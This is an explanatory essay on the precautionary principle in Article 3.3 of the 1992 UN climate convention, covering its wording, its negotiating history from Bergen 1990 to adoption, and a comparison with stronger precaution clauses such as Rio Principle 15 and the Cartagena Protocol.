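# The precautionary principle in Article 3.3 of the 1992 UN climate convention

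## What Article 3.3 says

The precautionary principle is the idea that a threat of serious harm can justify protective action before anyone has scientifically proved the harm. Article 3.3 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty on which the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement build, contains a version of this principle. Under the article, countries that have joined the treaty should take precautionary measures against climate change and should not postpone them because the science is incomplete, bearing in mind that climate policies should be cost-effective.

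An Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee (INC) drafted the convention between February 1991 and May 1992. More than 140 states took part, according to Laurence Boisson de Chazournes's 2008 introduction to the treaty, *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. The committee adopted the text in New York on 9 May 1992, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994. Nearly every state is now a Party, the treaty term for a state (or the European Union) that has joined. The United Nations (2026) announced in February that the United States' withdrawal will take effect on 27 February 2027.

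Joanna Depledge (2019), in *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC*, a handbook for negotiators, explains that the drafters knew the treaty would not solve the problem by itself and expected later agreements to strengthen it. This is what "framework" means in the convention's title. The convention therefore consists mostly of general duties and contains few numbers. Its ultimate objective, set out in Article 2, is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but the negotiators did not specify a figure for that level. The only emissions benchmark is soft, because developed countries must report on their policies "with the aim of" returning their emissions to 1990 levels.

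### Principles and commitments

Article 3 is headed "Principles" and Article 4 "Commitments". A commitment is something a Party must do, such as publish a national inventory of its emissions. *Legal Principles Relating to Climate Change* (Rajamani, Peel and colleagues, 2014), a report for the International Law Association, describes legal principles as considerations that decision-makers must take into account, and that set limits, offer guidance or settle conflicts between other rules. For example, Article 4 commits Parties to run a national programme of measures against climate change, but the negotiators did not specify how strong the programme must be. If a government reads that duty as allowing a token programme until climate models improve, Article 3.3 is a reason to reject that reading.

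The legal force of the principles depends on the opening words of Article 3, under which Parties, in their actions under the convention, "shall be guided, inter alia, by the following". In treaties, "shall" usually creates a binding duty, but here the duty is only to be guided. Article 3.3 itself uses "should", which usually marks a recommendation. "Inter alia" (among other things) also leaves Parties free to be guided by considerations outside the list. Depledge connects this phrasing with the United States, which wanted to limit the article's legal implications. She points to another device for doing so, a footnote in the adopted text, in the United Nations' *Report of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (1992), under which article titles serve solely to assist the reader. She notes that the word "principles" appears in the treaty's operative text only in the title of Article 3.

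Article 4, by contrast, repeatedly uses "shall". In 2025, the UN's International Court of Justice relied partly on that word when it found the Article 4 commitments legally binding. It treated the Article 3 principles as guides to interpretation, not as standalone obligations.

Under Article 4.1(g), Parties *shall* promote research to reduce the remaining uncertainties about the causes, effects, magnitude and timing of climate change. Article 3.3 uses the weaker verb *should* for the instruction to act without waiting for the results, although Article 4 also contains binding duties to adopt measures against climate change.

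### What scientists knew in 1990

The drafters could draw on the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), published in 1990. Two UN agencies had set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess climate research for governments. In the report, its scientists sorted their findings by how sure they were.

They were certain that a natural greenhouse effect keeps the Earth warmer than it would otherwise be. They were also certain that human emissions were substantially raising the concentrations of carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and the industrial gases called CFCs, and that this would on average warm the surface further. They calculated with confidence that carbon dioxide had caused more than half of the added greenhouse effect so far. They also calculated that people would have to cut emissions of the long-lived gases immediately by more than 60 percent to hold them at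 their 1990 concentrations.

They were much less sure about the size and speed of the warming. Using models, they projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade over the following century, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C, if there was little or no control of emissions. They attributed the range to an incomplete understanding of clouds, oceans, polar ice sheets and the sources and sinks of greenhouse gases. They also could not show that the human effect had already appeared in the temperature record. The surface had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C in a hundred years, which was broadly consistent with the models but also no larger than natural variability could produce. They thought unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more.

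The negotiators included both the confidence and the doubt in the treaty's preamble. It states that rising greenhouse gas concentrations "will result on average in an additional warming", which "may adversely affect natural ecosystems and humankind". It also acknowledges "many uncertainties" in climate predictions, particularly over timing, magnitude and regional patterns, in wording very close to the IPCC's. Governments had therefore accepted in 1992 that greenhouse gases would warm the planet, but they were still uncertain how much, how fast, where, and with what damage.

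Economists would classify much of this as uncertainty rather than risk. An insurer with decades of claims records faces risk when it covers houses against fire, because it knows roughly how many will burn but not which ones. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown. A government in 1990 that wanted the odds of warming at the top of the IPCC's range had several models that disagreed and no accepted way to work out how likely each was to be right. The standard way to handle risk is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and compare the total with the cost of prevention. Without probabilities, a government cannot do this calculation and needs another rule for deciding whether to act or wait.

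### The paragraph, clause by clause

Article 3.3 opens by recommending that Parties adopt precautionary measures, both to "anticipate, prevent or minimize" what causes climate change and to reduce the harm it does. This recommendation applies however uncertain the science is and however serious the threat. It is also undemanding, because the "or" means that a Party can follow it by reducing emissions from a source without stopping them.

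**The trigger.** The next sentence applies where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Either kind is enough. A drought that ruins three harvests is serious even if the fields recover, and the extinction of an obscure coastal plant is irreversible even if few people would call it serious. A "threat" must be less than an established harm, since otherwise the clause would have no purpose. Article 1 of the convention defines nine terms, but does not define "threat", "serious", "irreversible" or "precautionary".

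**The rule about uncertainty.** Where such a threat exists, "lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason for postponing" the measures. This excludes only one argument for delay. Under this wording, a government can still put off closing its coal mines because jobs are at stake or because it thinks richer countries should go first, but it should not give gaps in the science as its reason. The word "full" presupposes that there is already some evidence. A government that considers the evidence too thin to show any threat is disputing whether the rule applies at all, and the rule does not settle that dispute.

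Lawyers and philosophers call such a rule weak precaution. It holds that uncertainty is not a good enough reason for inaction, but it does not specify what action to take. For example, if inspectors suspect that a bridge is cracked, weak precaution means the city council may not leave it open merely because the engineers haven't finished their report. The council may still weigh the cost of closing the bridge, or set a weight limit instead. Strong precaution requires action, or forbids an activity, until someone has shown the activity to be safe. Medicines licensing comes close to this, since a company may not sell a new drug until it has satisfied the regulator with evidence of safety. Article 3.3 is a form of weak precaution. Its first sentence goes a little further than removing an excuse for inaction, because it recommends that Parties act, but it falls far short of banning emissions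 until emitters prove them harmless.

The same sentence adds a qualification, "taking into account" that climate policies should be "cost-effective so as to ensure global benefits at the lowest possible cost". Depledge writes that when governments negotiated the paragraph, they disagreed most about how to include cost-effectiveness. Cost-effectiveness is easily confused with cost-benefit analysis, and distinguishing the two helps explain the disagreement.

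Cost-effectiveness means reaching a chosen goal at the lowest cost. Suppose a country has decided to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 10 million tonnes. Insulating houses would cost $20 a tonne, or $200 million, and replacing power stations would cost $50 a tonne, or $500 million, so the country insulates houses. To judge whether 10 million tonnes is the right amount, the country needs a cost-benefit analysis, which compares the $200 million with the value of the damage avoided. If nobody knows whether a tonne of carbon dioxide does $5 or $100 worth of damage, the benefit could be anywhere from $50 million to $1 billion, and the analysis cannot show whether the insulation is worth buying.

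A cost-effectiveness test can therefore be applied while the damage is still unknown, but a cost-benefit test would allow scientific uncertainty to justify delay, which the preceding words were meant to prevent. On its face, the clause calls only for cost-effectiveness, and treats it as something to take into account rather than an express condition for acting. However, a reader who prefers cost-benefit analysis can cite the phrase "global benefits". Cost-effectiveness also requires a goal, and the convention's own goal has no number in it. Until governments agree on one, there is no fixed quantity of emission cuts for which to find the cheapest method.

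The last two sentences of Article 3.3 deal with keeping costs down. Policies should allow for different socio-economic contexts, so that a poor country need not copy a rich one. They should also be comprehensive, covering adaptation, every economic sector and all relevant "sources, sinks and reservoirs" of greenhouse gases. The treaty defines a source as something that releases a greenhouse gas, a sink as something that removes one from the atmosphere and a reservoir as something that stores one, so policies can cover power stations, growing forests and peat bogs. This breadth saves money, since a country can capture methane from its landfills if that is cheaper than changing its cars. It also makes no single measure essential, so a government without a carbon tax can point to its forests instead. Interested Parties may also work "cooperatively", which Depledge reads as an implicit endorsement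 of market-based mechanisms, under which one country can pay for cheaper emission cuts in another.

### What the drafters left open

Article 3.3 sets no threshold for how much evidence makes a threat, such as a probability or a minimum level of scientific agreement. This matters less for climate change in general than for particular harms, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, about which scientists in 1990 had much less evidence. The Parties recorded their concern about warming in the preamble, so they would find it awkward to deny that any threat existed.

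Article 3.3 also leaves open how much action is due. The preamble recognises that various climate measures "can be justified economically in their own right". These are no-regrets measures, worth taking even if the feared harm never comes. Better insulation in public buildings, for example, pays for itself through lower fuel bills. A government that took only these measures could claim to be following Article 3.3, and so could one that made the 60 percent cut the IPCC had calculated. The negotiators left the amount to later bargaining. Article 4.2(d) obliged the Parties to review, in the light of the best available science, whether the developed countries' commitments were adequate, first at their opening conference and again by the end of 1998.

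Article 3.3 does not assign the burden of proof, which determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if there is not enough of it. A government can act without waiting for proof of harm, but one that prefers to wait has no duty to prove that waiting is safe, and neither does a company that burns coal. In practice, this probably leaves most of the burden with those asking for stronger measures. They do not have to prove the harm in full, but they still have to persuade others that the threat is serious and that the proposed measure is worth its cost.

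The convention sets no penalty for a Party that ignores Article 3.3. Under Article 14, the Parties to a dispute can negotiate or ask for a conciliation commission, but the case can go to the International Court of Justice or an arbitrator only if the states concerned have accepted that route. Article 13 raised the possibility of a gentler procedure, a consultative process to help Parties that have difficulty carrying out the treaty. Boisson de Chazournes recounts that the group designing it finished work in 1998 without agreeing on how many members the consultative committee should have, how long they should serve, or how to divide the seats among regions.

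## How the wording was negotiated, 1990–1992

The sentence about scientific certainty in Article 3.3 is older than the committee that adopted it. Ministers from Europe and North America agreed on it in May 1990, at a conference on sustainable development in Bergen, Norway. When the climate negotiations opened nine months later, precaution had wide support, but governments disagreed over whether it should create a duty, where in the treaty it belonged and how to account for cost.

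The idea of acting early was already familiar. In December 1988 the UN General Assembly warned that the effects of global warming could be "disastrous for mankind if timely steps are not taken at all levels", words that the United States quoted in its written statement to the International Court of Justice (2024). The Assembly based this warning on "emerging evidence" but, unlike the Bergen ministers, did not explain how governments should treat the gaps in that evidence.

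### Two declarations in 1990

The Bergen declaration named the precautionary principle and required governments to base their policies on it. Environmental measures had to "anticipate, prevent and attack" the causes of environmental degradation. Where there were threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason for postponing preventive measures. Its paragraph on the principle covered the environment in general and did not mention cost.

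Six months later, ministers adapted the paragraph for climate change at the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva, a much wider gathering. Weinger (2023), in *Thirty years on*, a study of the negotiations based on UN recordings and papers, counts 908 participants from 137 countries at the ministerial sessions. In their declaration of 7 November 1990, the ministers kept the Bergen sentence about certainty but changed the words around it. They wrote of "precautionary measures" instead of the precautionary principle and added "or minimize" to the list of what the measures must do. They also asked for attention to different socio-economic contexts, a concern of the developing countries that had not been in Bergen, and put "cost-effective" before the measures that uncertainty should not delay.

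The Geneva paragraph is less firm than its "must" suggests. It sets out what precautionary measures have to do, but no one in particular has to take them, so a government that adopted none would not have broken it.

### A duty or an expression of need

The INC first met in February 1991. On 25 March, the Labour politician Paul Flynn asked in Parliament for the British government's policy on including "a commitment to the precautionary principle" in the convention. According to Parliament's official record (Hansard, 1991), the junior environment minister Tony Baldry replied that he hoped the convention would include "an expression of the need for precautionary action" against serious or irreversible threats. It is hard to see how a state could break an expression of need in the way it could break the commitment Flynn had asked about.

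The small island states wanted the commitment. Some of them lie so low that rising seas could make them uninhabitable, and the group had formed the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) to negotiate together. AOSIS's *The 1991 Proposal on Elements for a Framework Convention on Climate Change*, dated 4 June 1991, outlines a complete treaty. Precaution is the first of its eight governing principles. Where there is "sufficient evidence to identify a threat" of serious or irreversible harm, it establishes "a duty to take measures" against the causes, even without conclusive scientific proof.

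The ministers in 1990 had ruled out one excuse for delay. Under the islands' version, a state that took no measures once the evidence was sufficient would be in breach, whatever its excuse. For example, a government that kept all its coal plants running to protect miners' jobs would still have to take some kind of measure.

The islands' principle was a mild form of strong precaution. It required enough evidence to identify a threat before it applied, and it did not require emitters to prove that their emissions were safe. The definition did not specify how much action was due. The islands addressed that in a separate general objective, under which Parties would take all necessary measures to ensure that activities under their control "do not contribute to climate change". Read literally, this would have been an enormous undertaking, although another principle allowed states to act according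 to their means and capabilities. Cost-effectiveness was not among the eight principles.

At the start, by contrast, the United States agreed in principle that the world needed an environmental treaty but did not want any binding duty to cut emissions, according to a historical note from the United Nations (2009). Weinger quotes informal papers in which the American and British delegations opposed specific emission commitments and asked for more analysis of the costs and benefits of an international response. Both delegations accepted that "prudent steps may be taken by nations even in the face of great uncertainty". This wording only permits states to act before there is proof, whereas the islands wanted to require it. States hardly need a treaty's permission to limit their own emissions. The request for more cost-benefit analysis could also lead to long delays while the damage remained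 unknown.

In its paper, China gave another reason for waiting, calling an appropriate level of economic development "the prerequisite for adopting concrete control measures". A precaution clause like the ministers' would not address this argument, which concerns poverty rather than the state of the science.

Weinger lists the precautionary principle among the proposals of a "Third World Front" and contrasts these with the "wait and see" approach of industrialised countries. This contrast fits the island states and the United States fairly well, but it is less convincing for precaution in general. European and North American ministers had written the Bergen sentence, and Britain wanted something like it in the treaty. Among developing countries, oil exporters feared that a climate regime would reduce their revenue. The more important division was probably over whether precaution would oblige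 anyone to act.

### Precaution in the negotiating sessions

The official session reports rarely identify the countries behind an opinion, but they show the general argument. Representatives of 40 states spoke about principles on one day in June 1991. Edmundo de Alba-Alcaraz of Mexico, a co-chairman of the working group on commitments, then reported "varying degrees of support" for 14 concepts and approaches, with precaution and cost-effectiveness listed separately. According to the United Nations report, some delegations questioned whether the convention needed a separate section on principles. Several others recommended the ministerial declaration of November 1990 as guidance, which already contained a paragraph on precaution.

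The next session opened in Nairobi in September. Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, told the delegates that they must proceed without delay on the basis of the precautionary principle, despite the scientific uncertainties. He added that they needed to know the costs of both inaction and responding. At the end of the session, de Alba-Alcaraz reported broad support for including precaution, along with sovereignty, equity and "common but differentiated responsibility", the idea that all states should protect the climate but that some, chiefly the rich ones, should do more. But the delegations disagreed about including the polluter pays principle, under which those who cause environmental damage pay to repair it.

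Precaution had broad support, but the United Nations report says that delegations disagreed on how to word the supported principles and where to put them in the convention. Most delegations considered a chapter on principles indispensable because it would give direction to the commitments. Some questioned the need for one, and several thought that parts of it belonged in the preamble or among the commitments.

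Where precaution appeared in the convention would affect its legal force. States use a preamble to explain why they are making a treaty, and it does not normally create duties. Wording placed among the commitments would probably bind them. A chapter on principles fell somewhere between the two, and its legal effect was harder to predict.

Support for precaution also did little to settle the argument over emissions. In Nairobi, many delegations proposed that developed countries stabilise their carbon dioxide emissions at 1990 levels by 2000. At the next session, in Geneva in December, the American delegate asked whether the committee was working towards a specific, quantitative and legally binding convention or a general and flexible one, according to notes in the UNFCCC (1991) archive. The delegate preferred the second because it was achievable in the limited time available. Governments on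 both sides could accept the sentence about scientific certainty because it contained no amount or date.

Delegates also argued over how confidently to describe the threat. The same UNFCCC notes include a request from Micronesia, an island state, to keep the IPCC's language in the preamble, including "substantially" and "will". If the negotiators had replaced "will" with "may" in the passage on warming, a government could more easily have argued that there was no threat to take precautions against. The adopted preamble kept both words.

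### The draft of December 1991

On 19 December 1991 the secretariat compiled the texts under discussion into the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Consolidated Working Document* (1991). Square brackets marked the wording the delegations had not agreed on. Paragraph 5 of the chapter on principles covered precaution in almost the same words as the ministerial declaration of 1990, without the islands' "duty to take measures".

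One pair of brackets in paragraph 5 enclosed the word "cost-effective". Some delegation, not identified in the draft, had therefore reopened a point that ministers had accepted a year earlier. Paragraph 9, which had no brackets, was devoted to cost-effectiveness. Under it, climate policies should be cost-effective, and to achieve this they should be comprehensive and cover all relevant sources and sinks of greenhouse gases and all economic sectors. The delegations therefore seem to have largely agreed on cost-effectiveness as a general aim of climate policy, but not on whether it should limit the rule about uncertainty.

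In the final text, the negotiators joined the two paragraphs. The table follows the main elements through the five versions.

| Version | Who should act | What the measures should do about the causes of harm | Place of cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen declaration, May 1990 | No specific actor | "anticipate, prevent and attack" | Absent |
| Second World Climate Conference, November 1990 | No specific actor | "anticipate, prevent, attack, or minimize" | An adjective on "measures" |
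| AOSIS proposal, June 1991 | States under a "duty" | "anticipate prevent and attack" | Absent |
| Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee draft, December 1991 | No specific actor | "anticipate, prevent, attack, or minimize" | A bracketed adjective, and a separate paragraph |
| Article 3.3, May 1992 | "The Parties should" | "anticipate, prevent or minimize" | A consideration to take into account |

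The first sentence of Article 3.3 was both a gain and a loss for supporters of precaution. The December draft listed qualities that measures "must" have but did not require anyone to adopt them. The final text assigns the measures to the Parties, but only with the verb "should". The negotiators also removed "attack", the most forceful verb in the list, which had been there since Bergen.

### From an adjective to a consideration

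The bracketed adjective in the December draft, "cost-effective", would have narrowed the rule against using uncertainty as a reason to postpone measures. The rule would have covered only cost-effective measures. In the final text, it covers "such measures", meaning the precautionary measures in the first sentence, and a separate clause on cost follows.

Suppose a government can reduce emissions by planting forests at $20 a tonne or by buying electric buses at $90 a tonne, and has enough land to reach its target with forests alone. It postpones the buses, citing the uncertain science of warming. If the rule covered only "cost-effective" measures, the government would have a good defence, because forests would produce the same reduction for less and the rule would not apply to the buses. Under the final wording, it should not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone even the buses. It may still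 reject them as too expensive, but that would be a reason to plant forests instead of waiting.

The difference would be greater where nobody knows what a measure will cost. In 1991 a government could only guess at the price of cutting emissions with a technology that engineers had barely tested. If the rule protected only cost-effective measures, a reluctant government could say that nobody had yet shown this one to be cost-effective, and wait for better figures. It could then justify delay by citing uncertainty about cost, even though the rule no longer let it cite uncertainty about climate. The final wording makes this argument harder, since a measure doesn't have to be shown to be cost-effective before the rule applies to it.

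The adjective would also have invited disputes over its meaning, because without a numerical goal in the convention, governments could easily have started using it to mean "worth the money". The final text reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the clause about cost applies to climate "policies and measures" in general. A government can therefore defend one expensive measure as part of a programme that is cheap overall.

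The words "taking into account" can also be read in a way less favourable to precaution. They come directly after the ban on using uncertainty as an excuse, and may qualify the ban itself. A government could then argue that it should weigh the expense of a measure before deciding whether scientific doubts justify delaying it. The grammar allows this reading, although it would restore much of what the negotiators took out when they removed the adjective.

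Supporters of cost-effectiveness also gave up the adjective "cost-effective" before "measures", but in return they brought most of paragraph 9 into the precaution paragraph, where about three-fifths of the words now concern cost and how to keep it low. The rule about uncertainty is in the same sentence as the cost clause, so anyone who quotes the rule in full has to quote both. Rio Principle 15, the precaution clause of the non-binding declaration adopted a month later, kept the adjective.

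### The opening words of Article 3

The December draft had no introductory text before its principles, and some of the principles were strongly worded. Paragraph 3(a) read "All States have an obligation to protect the climate", and only the next word, "system", was in dispute. Under paragraph 2, all states had a duty to aim at sustainable development. These sentences applied to every state, whether or not it joined the convention.

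The United States objected to having an article on principles at all. Daniel Bodansky, an American international lawyer, explained in his 1993 commentary on the convention in the *Yale Journal of International Law* that the United States thought the principles' legal status was unclear. If they merely explained the Parties' intentions or helped readers interpret the commitments, they would do the same job as the preamble. If they were commitments, the negotiators should label them as such. Some delegations raised similar doubts in Nairobi about the place of the principles.

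Most delegations wanted the article, and it stayed. Bodansky describes three changes that the United States obtained in return. The negotiators added an opening sentence that made the principles a guide for the Parties' actions under the convention. They replaced "States" with "Parties". They put "inter alia" in the opening sentence so that the list of principles would not be exhaustive.

Bodansky attributes these changes to a concern about customary international law, the rules that bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them and believe that the law requires it. Treaties can serve as evidence of such rules. An island state suing a large emitter over flooding, for example, might rely on general law rather than the convention. Under the December wording, its lawyers could have cited a text in which governments declared that "all States" had an obligation to protect the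 climate. The final wording lets the emitter reply that the principles guide only the Parties, and only when they are carrying out this treaty.

The island states had proposed a different opening. In the AOSIS outline, the convention "shall be based upon and interpreted in the context of" its principles, so a lawyer could have used them to interpret every commitment in the treaty. Under the adopted wording, a government that wants to apply cost-benefit analysis can present that analysis as one of the other considerations that may guide it.

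These changes affected the precaution paragraph less than some of the other principles. That paragraph had never been addressed to "all States", and its rule about uncertainty had used "should" since Bergen. The changes weakened the obligation to protect the climate more, turning it into a statement in Article 3.1 that the Parties "should protect the climate system".

### Who got what

The island states obtained a precaution clause in the body of the treaty rather than the preamble, but the clause recommended, rather than required, that the Parties take precautionary measures. They also lost the polluter pays principle, for which the December draft had offered two rival versions, both providing for compensation for environmental damage. The British government got very nearly what Baldry had hoped for in March 1991, an expression of the need for precaution, and the clause had the same trigger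 as his, serious or irreversible threats.

The United States failed to keep principles out of the treaty's articles, but it obtained the opening words and a clause that imposed no specific obligation on it. The last sentence of Article 3.3, on cooperative efforts, suited countries that wanted to pay for emission cuts abroad. Weinger reports that Norway and Germany had proposed a "clearing-house" through which industrial states could offset their own commitments by funding projects in developing countries. Developing countries kept the reference to different socio-economic contexts, but what had been a separate sentence about precautionary measures in the December draft became part of a list of ways to make policies cost-effective in the final text.

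The INC, chaired by Jean Ripert of France, adopted the convention on 9 May 1992 to a standing ovation. Several delegations then objected, in statements that Weinger transcribes from the recordings. Iran, Bangladesh and Benin regretted that the text left out the right to development. Malaysia's delegate complained that rich countries had dictated key parts "on a take it or leave it basis" and that the text did not commit them to stabilising their emissions. None of the objections Weinger quotes concerns the precaution paragraph.

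## Stronger precaution clauses compared with Article 3.3

Governments and campaigners have put the precautionary principle into many texts besides the climate convention. *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle* (Applegate 2002) cites a survey by the lawyer Arie Trouwborst, who found it in 53 binding and 45 non-binding international instruments. Some of these are much stricter than Article 3.3, and critics of the principle usually have those in mind.

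### Rio Principle 15

Rio Principle 15 is the clause most similar to Article 3.3 and the most widely agreed version of the principle, according to *Uncertainty and Precaution* (2001), a draft study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Under the first sentence of Principle 15, states "shall" widely apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". Under the second, if serious or irreversible damage threatens, gaps in the science "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures".

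Rio Principle 15 uses "shall", which is firmer than the "should" in Article 3.3, but the Rio Declaration is not binding. The climate convention is a binding treaty with a softer verb, so a state risks little under either clause by doing nothing. The word "cost-effective" makes a more practical difference, because it limits the measures that Principle 15 protects from postponement.

Negotiators settled the two texts within weeks of each other. *The Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (Chee Yoke Ling, 2012), by an observer who later joined Malaysia's delegation, describes the last preparatory session for Rio, which ended in New York on 3 April 1992. Delegates had already accepted precaution in a chapter on toxic chemicals, and concern about global warming and the ozone layer put pressure on the states still reluctant. The chairman, Tommy Koh of Singapore, warned that amending any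 of the 27 principles could unravel the whole package. The INC adopted the climate convention five weeks later without the adjective. Many of the same governments had just agreed to the Rio wording, so the INC's members probably knew it. The difference is therefore unlikely to be an accident.

Rio Principle 15 refers to a precautionary "approach", while Article 3.3 refers only to precautionary "measures". Nicolas de Sadeleer, in *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law*, says that American policy-makers, among others, prefer "approach" because they think it carries less legal weight, while the institutions of the European Community preferred "principle". He considers the dispute a semantic squabble. This seems right for the texts compared here, because the Bamako Convention, one of the strictest, uses both "approach" and "principle" in a single paragraph.

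### Four stronger texts

The oldest of the four is the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), a non-binding resolution that passed by 111 votes to 1 (the United States), with 18 abstentions. Paragraph 11 calls on states to avoid activities likely to cause irreversible damage to nature. Activities likely to pose a "significant risk" need an exhaustive examination first, and their proponents must demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. Where the potential adverse effects "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed".

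The Charter gives uncertainty the opposite role from Article 3.3, because it treats gaps in the science as themselves a reason to stop an activity. Applied literally in 1990, when the IPCC could not yet say how fast the planet would warm, the Charter would have required coal power stations to close, but no government that voted for it drew that conclusion.

African states wrote the *Bamako Convention on the Ban of the Import into Africa* (1991) because they thought an earlier global treaty on hazardous waste was too weak. That treaty let rich countries ship waste to poor ones if the receiving government consented. The Bamako Convention bans all imports of hazardous waste into Africa from non-member countries and makes them a crime.

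The precaution clause concerns pollution within Africa. In the treaty text on InforMEA, a UN database of environmental agreements, each Party "shall strive" to prevent the release of substances that "may cause harm", without waiting for scientific proof. The harm need not be serious or irreversible. The Parties must also promote clean production methods and may not rely on the idea that nature can safely absorb a certain amount of pollution. The convention's definition of clean production excludes "end-of-pipe" controls, such as a filter on a factory chimney. Producers of hazardous waste face strict, unlimited liability, so they pay for all the damage even if they were not careless. But "shall strive" obliges the Parties only to try, and a separate duty to minimise waste takes economic conditions into account.

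The Wingspread Statement came out of a meeting held without government backing in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American campaign group, and its partners invited 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others to a conference centre in Wisconsin. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they agreed that when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, precautionary measures "should be taken", even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. The proponent of the activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof, which the organisers explained as a duty to vouch that the activity is harmless. Decision-makers should also examine all the alternatives, including no action.

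The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000) covers trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered seed. Under its main precaution clause, a lack of scientific certainty about the possible adverse effects "shall not prevent" an importing country from taking a decision, as appropriate, to avoid or reduce them. The clause looks weak because it allows the country to refuse the seed but does not require it to. The negotiators cited Rio Principle 15 as the basis of the protocol.

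The procedure around the clause makes it stronger. Before a first shipment of seed for planting, the exporting side must notify the importing country, which has 270 days to approve it, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. Missing the deadline does not count as consent. The importing country must ensure that the risks are assessed, but it can require the exporter to do the assessment and pay for it. A company therefore needs a decision in its favour to sell modified maize, whereas Article 3.3 does not require any such approval for emitting carbon dioxide.

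The table sets the six clauses side by side.

| Clause | Threat required | Evidence required | What follows | Burden of proof | Place of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3.3 (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage, for the rule about uncertainty | Less than full certainty, with no stated minimum | Action recommended, and uncertainty no reason for delay | Not assigned | A consideration to take into account |
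| Rio Principle 15 (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty, with no stated minimum | Uncertainty no reason for delay | Not assigned | The rule covers only cost-effective measures |
| World Charter for Nature, paragraph 11(b) (1982) | Significant risk to nature | The activity is "likely" to pose the risk | Activity should not proceed while its effects are not fully understood | On the proponent | Benefits must outweigh potential damage |
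| Bamako Convention, Article 4.3(f) (1991) | Any harm to people or the environment | The substance "may" cause harm | Parties must strive to prevent its release | Not assigned in so many words | Absent from the clause |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causal links may be unproved | Precautionary measures should be taken | On the proponent | Absent |
| Cartagena Protocol, Article 10.6 (2000) | Any potential adverse effect on biological diversity | A risk assessment, which may be inconclusive | The importing country may refuse or restrict the import | The importing country can make the exporter assess the risk | Absent from the clause |

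Applegate argues that critics, led by the United States and business, have gradually tamed the principle "from a tiger to a housecat". He points out that declarations on the North Sea in the 1980s applied to possibly damaging effects of any size, and that the requirement that damage be "serious or irreversible" came later. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and plant and animal health, which followed Rio, shifts the burden to the regulator by requiring a government that restricts a product without sufficient evidence to look for more and to review the restriction within a reasonable time.

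Precaution clauses did become less strict, but not steadily. The Bergen ministers limited their clause to serious or irreversible threats in 1990, a year before the stricter Bamako Convention. Applegate also says that the Bamako Convention had not entered into force and takes this as a possible sign that enthusiasm for strict rules had waned, but the convention had entered into force on 22 April 1998.

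He mentions other explanations, including that strict clauses tend to appear in non-binding texts, regional agreements and treaties about unpopular activities. Who bears the costs probably matters too. The Bamako import ban fell mainly on waste producers outside Africa, and the Cartagena Protocol lets a country refuse another country's seed. A strict version of Article 3.3 would have required governments to restrict their own power stations, cars and steelworks.

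### Stewart's four versions

Richard Stewart, an American professor of environmental law, sorted the many formulations by what they tell a regulator to do. Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, distinguishes four versions:

1. **Non-preclusion.** Scientific uncertainty should not automatically prevent the regulation of an activity that may cause significant harm.
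2. **Margin of safety.** Regulators should limit an activity to a level safely below the one at which anyone has observed or predicted harm.
3. **Best available technology.** An activity with an uncertain potential for significant harm must use the best available technology to reduce the risk, unless its proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk.
4. **Prohibition.** Regulators should ban such an activity unless its proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk.

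The first two versions are weak and the last two are strong. Suppose a factory wants to discharge a new solvent into a river, and fish in laboratory tanks have shown no ill effects below 10 milligrams per litre. Under non-preclusion, the regulator may set a limit even though nobody has tested the solvent on wild fish. With a margin of safety, the limit might be 1 milligram per litre. Under the third version, the factory must install the best treatment plant on the market, however little solvent it discharges. Under the fourth, it may not discharge any solvent until it has shown that the solvent is harmless.

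Article 3.3 and Rio Principle 15 both contain a non-preclusion rule, under which a lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason to postpone measures. The World Charter for Nature comes closest to prohibition. Its paragraph 11(b) comes close to expressly placing the whole burden of proving safety on the creator of the risk, and the Wingspread Statement does so in one sentence, although Applegate writes that no actual version of the principle does.

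Stewart rejects the strong versions because he thinks uncertainty alone does not justify precaution. For example, decades of records might show that one pesticide has a 5% chance of poisoning a water supply, while experts disagree about a second pesticide but give estimates that average 5%. A strong clause could ban the second but not the first, although a regulator has no more reason to expect harm from the second. Stewart would let regulators consider people's aversion to very large losses and the value of learning more before they allow a risky activity. Both may justify strict controls, but regulators would have to argue for them case by case.

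### A new gas under the weakest and strongest clauses

An invented example shows how much the choice of clause can matter. A company wants to sell a new refrigerator gas that would save its customers $300 million a year. One laboratory estimates a 5% chance that leaked gas will build up in farmland and reduce harvests for a century, at a total cost of $20 billion. A second laboratory thinks this cannot happen. Five years of tests, costing $40 million, might resolve the disagreement. Sealed valves would stop most leaks for $10 million a year.

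Rio Principle 15 gives the regulator the weakest basis for acting. It applies only if officials decide that one laboratory's figure of 5% amounts to a threat. If they do, they may not use the laboratories' disagreement as a reason to postpone the valves, because valves are a cheap way to reduce the risk. They may still reject the valves for another reason, such as the burden on small manufacturers. If they consider a ban, the company can reply that valves provide most of the protection at a small fraction of the price, so a ban is not cost-effective and the rule does not cover it. The gas will probably go on sale, perhaps with valves.

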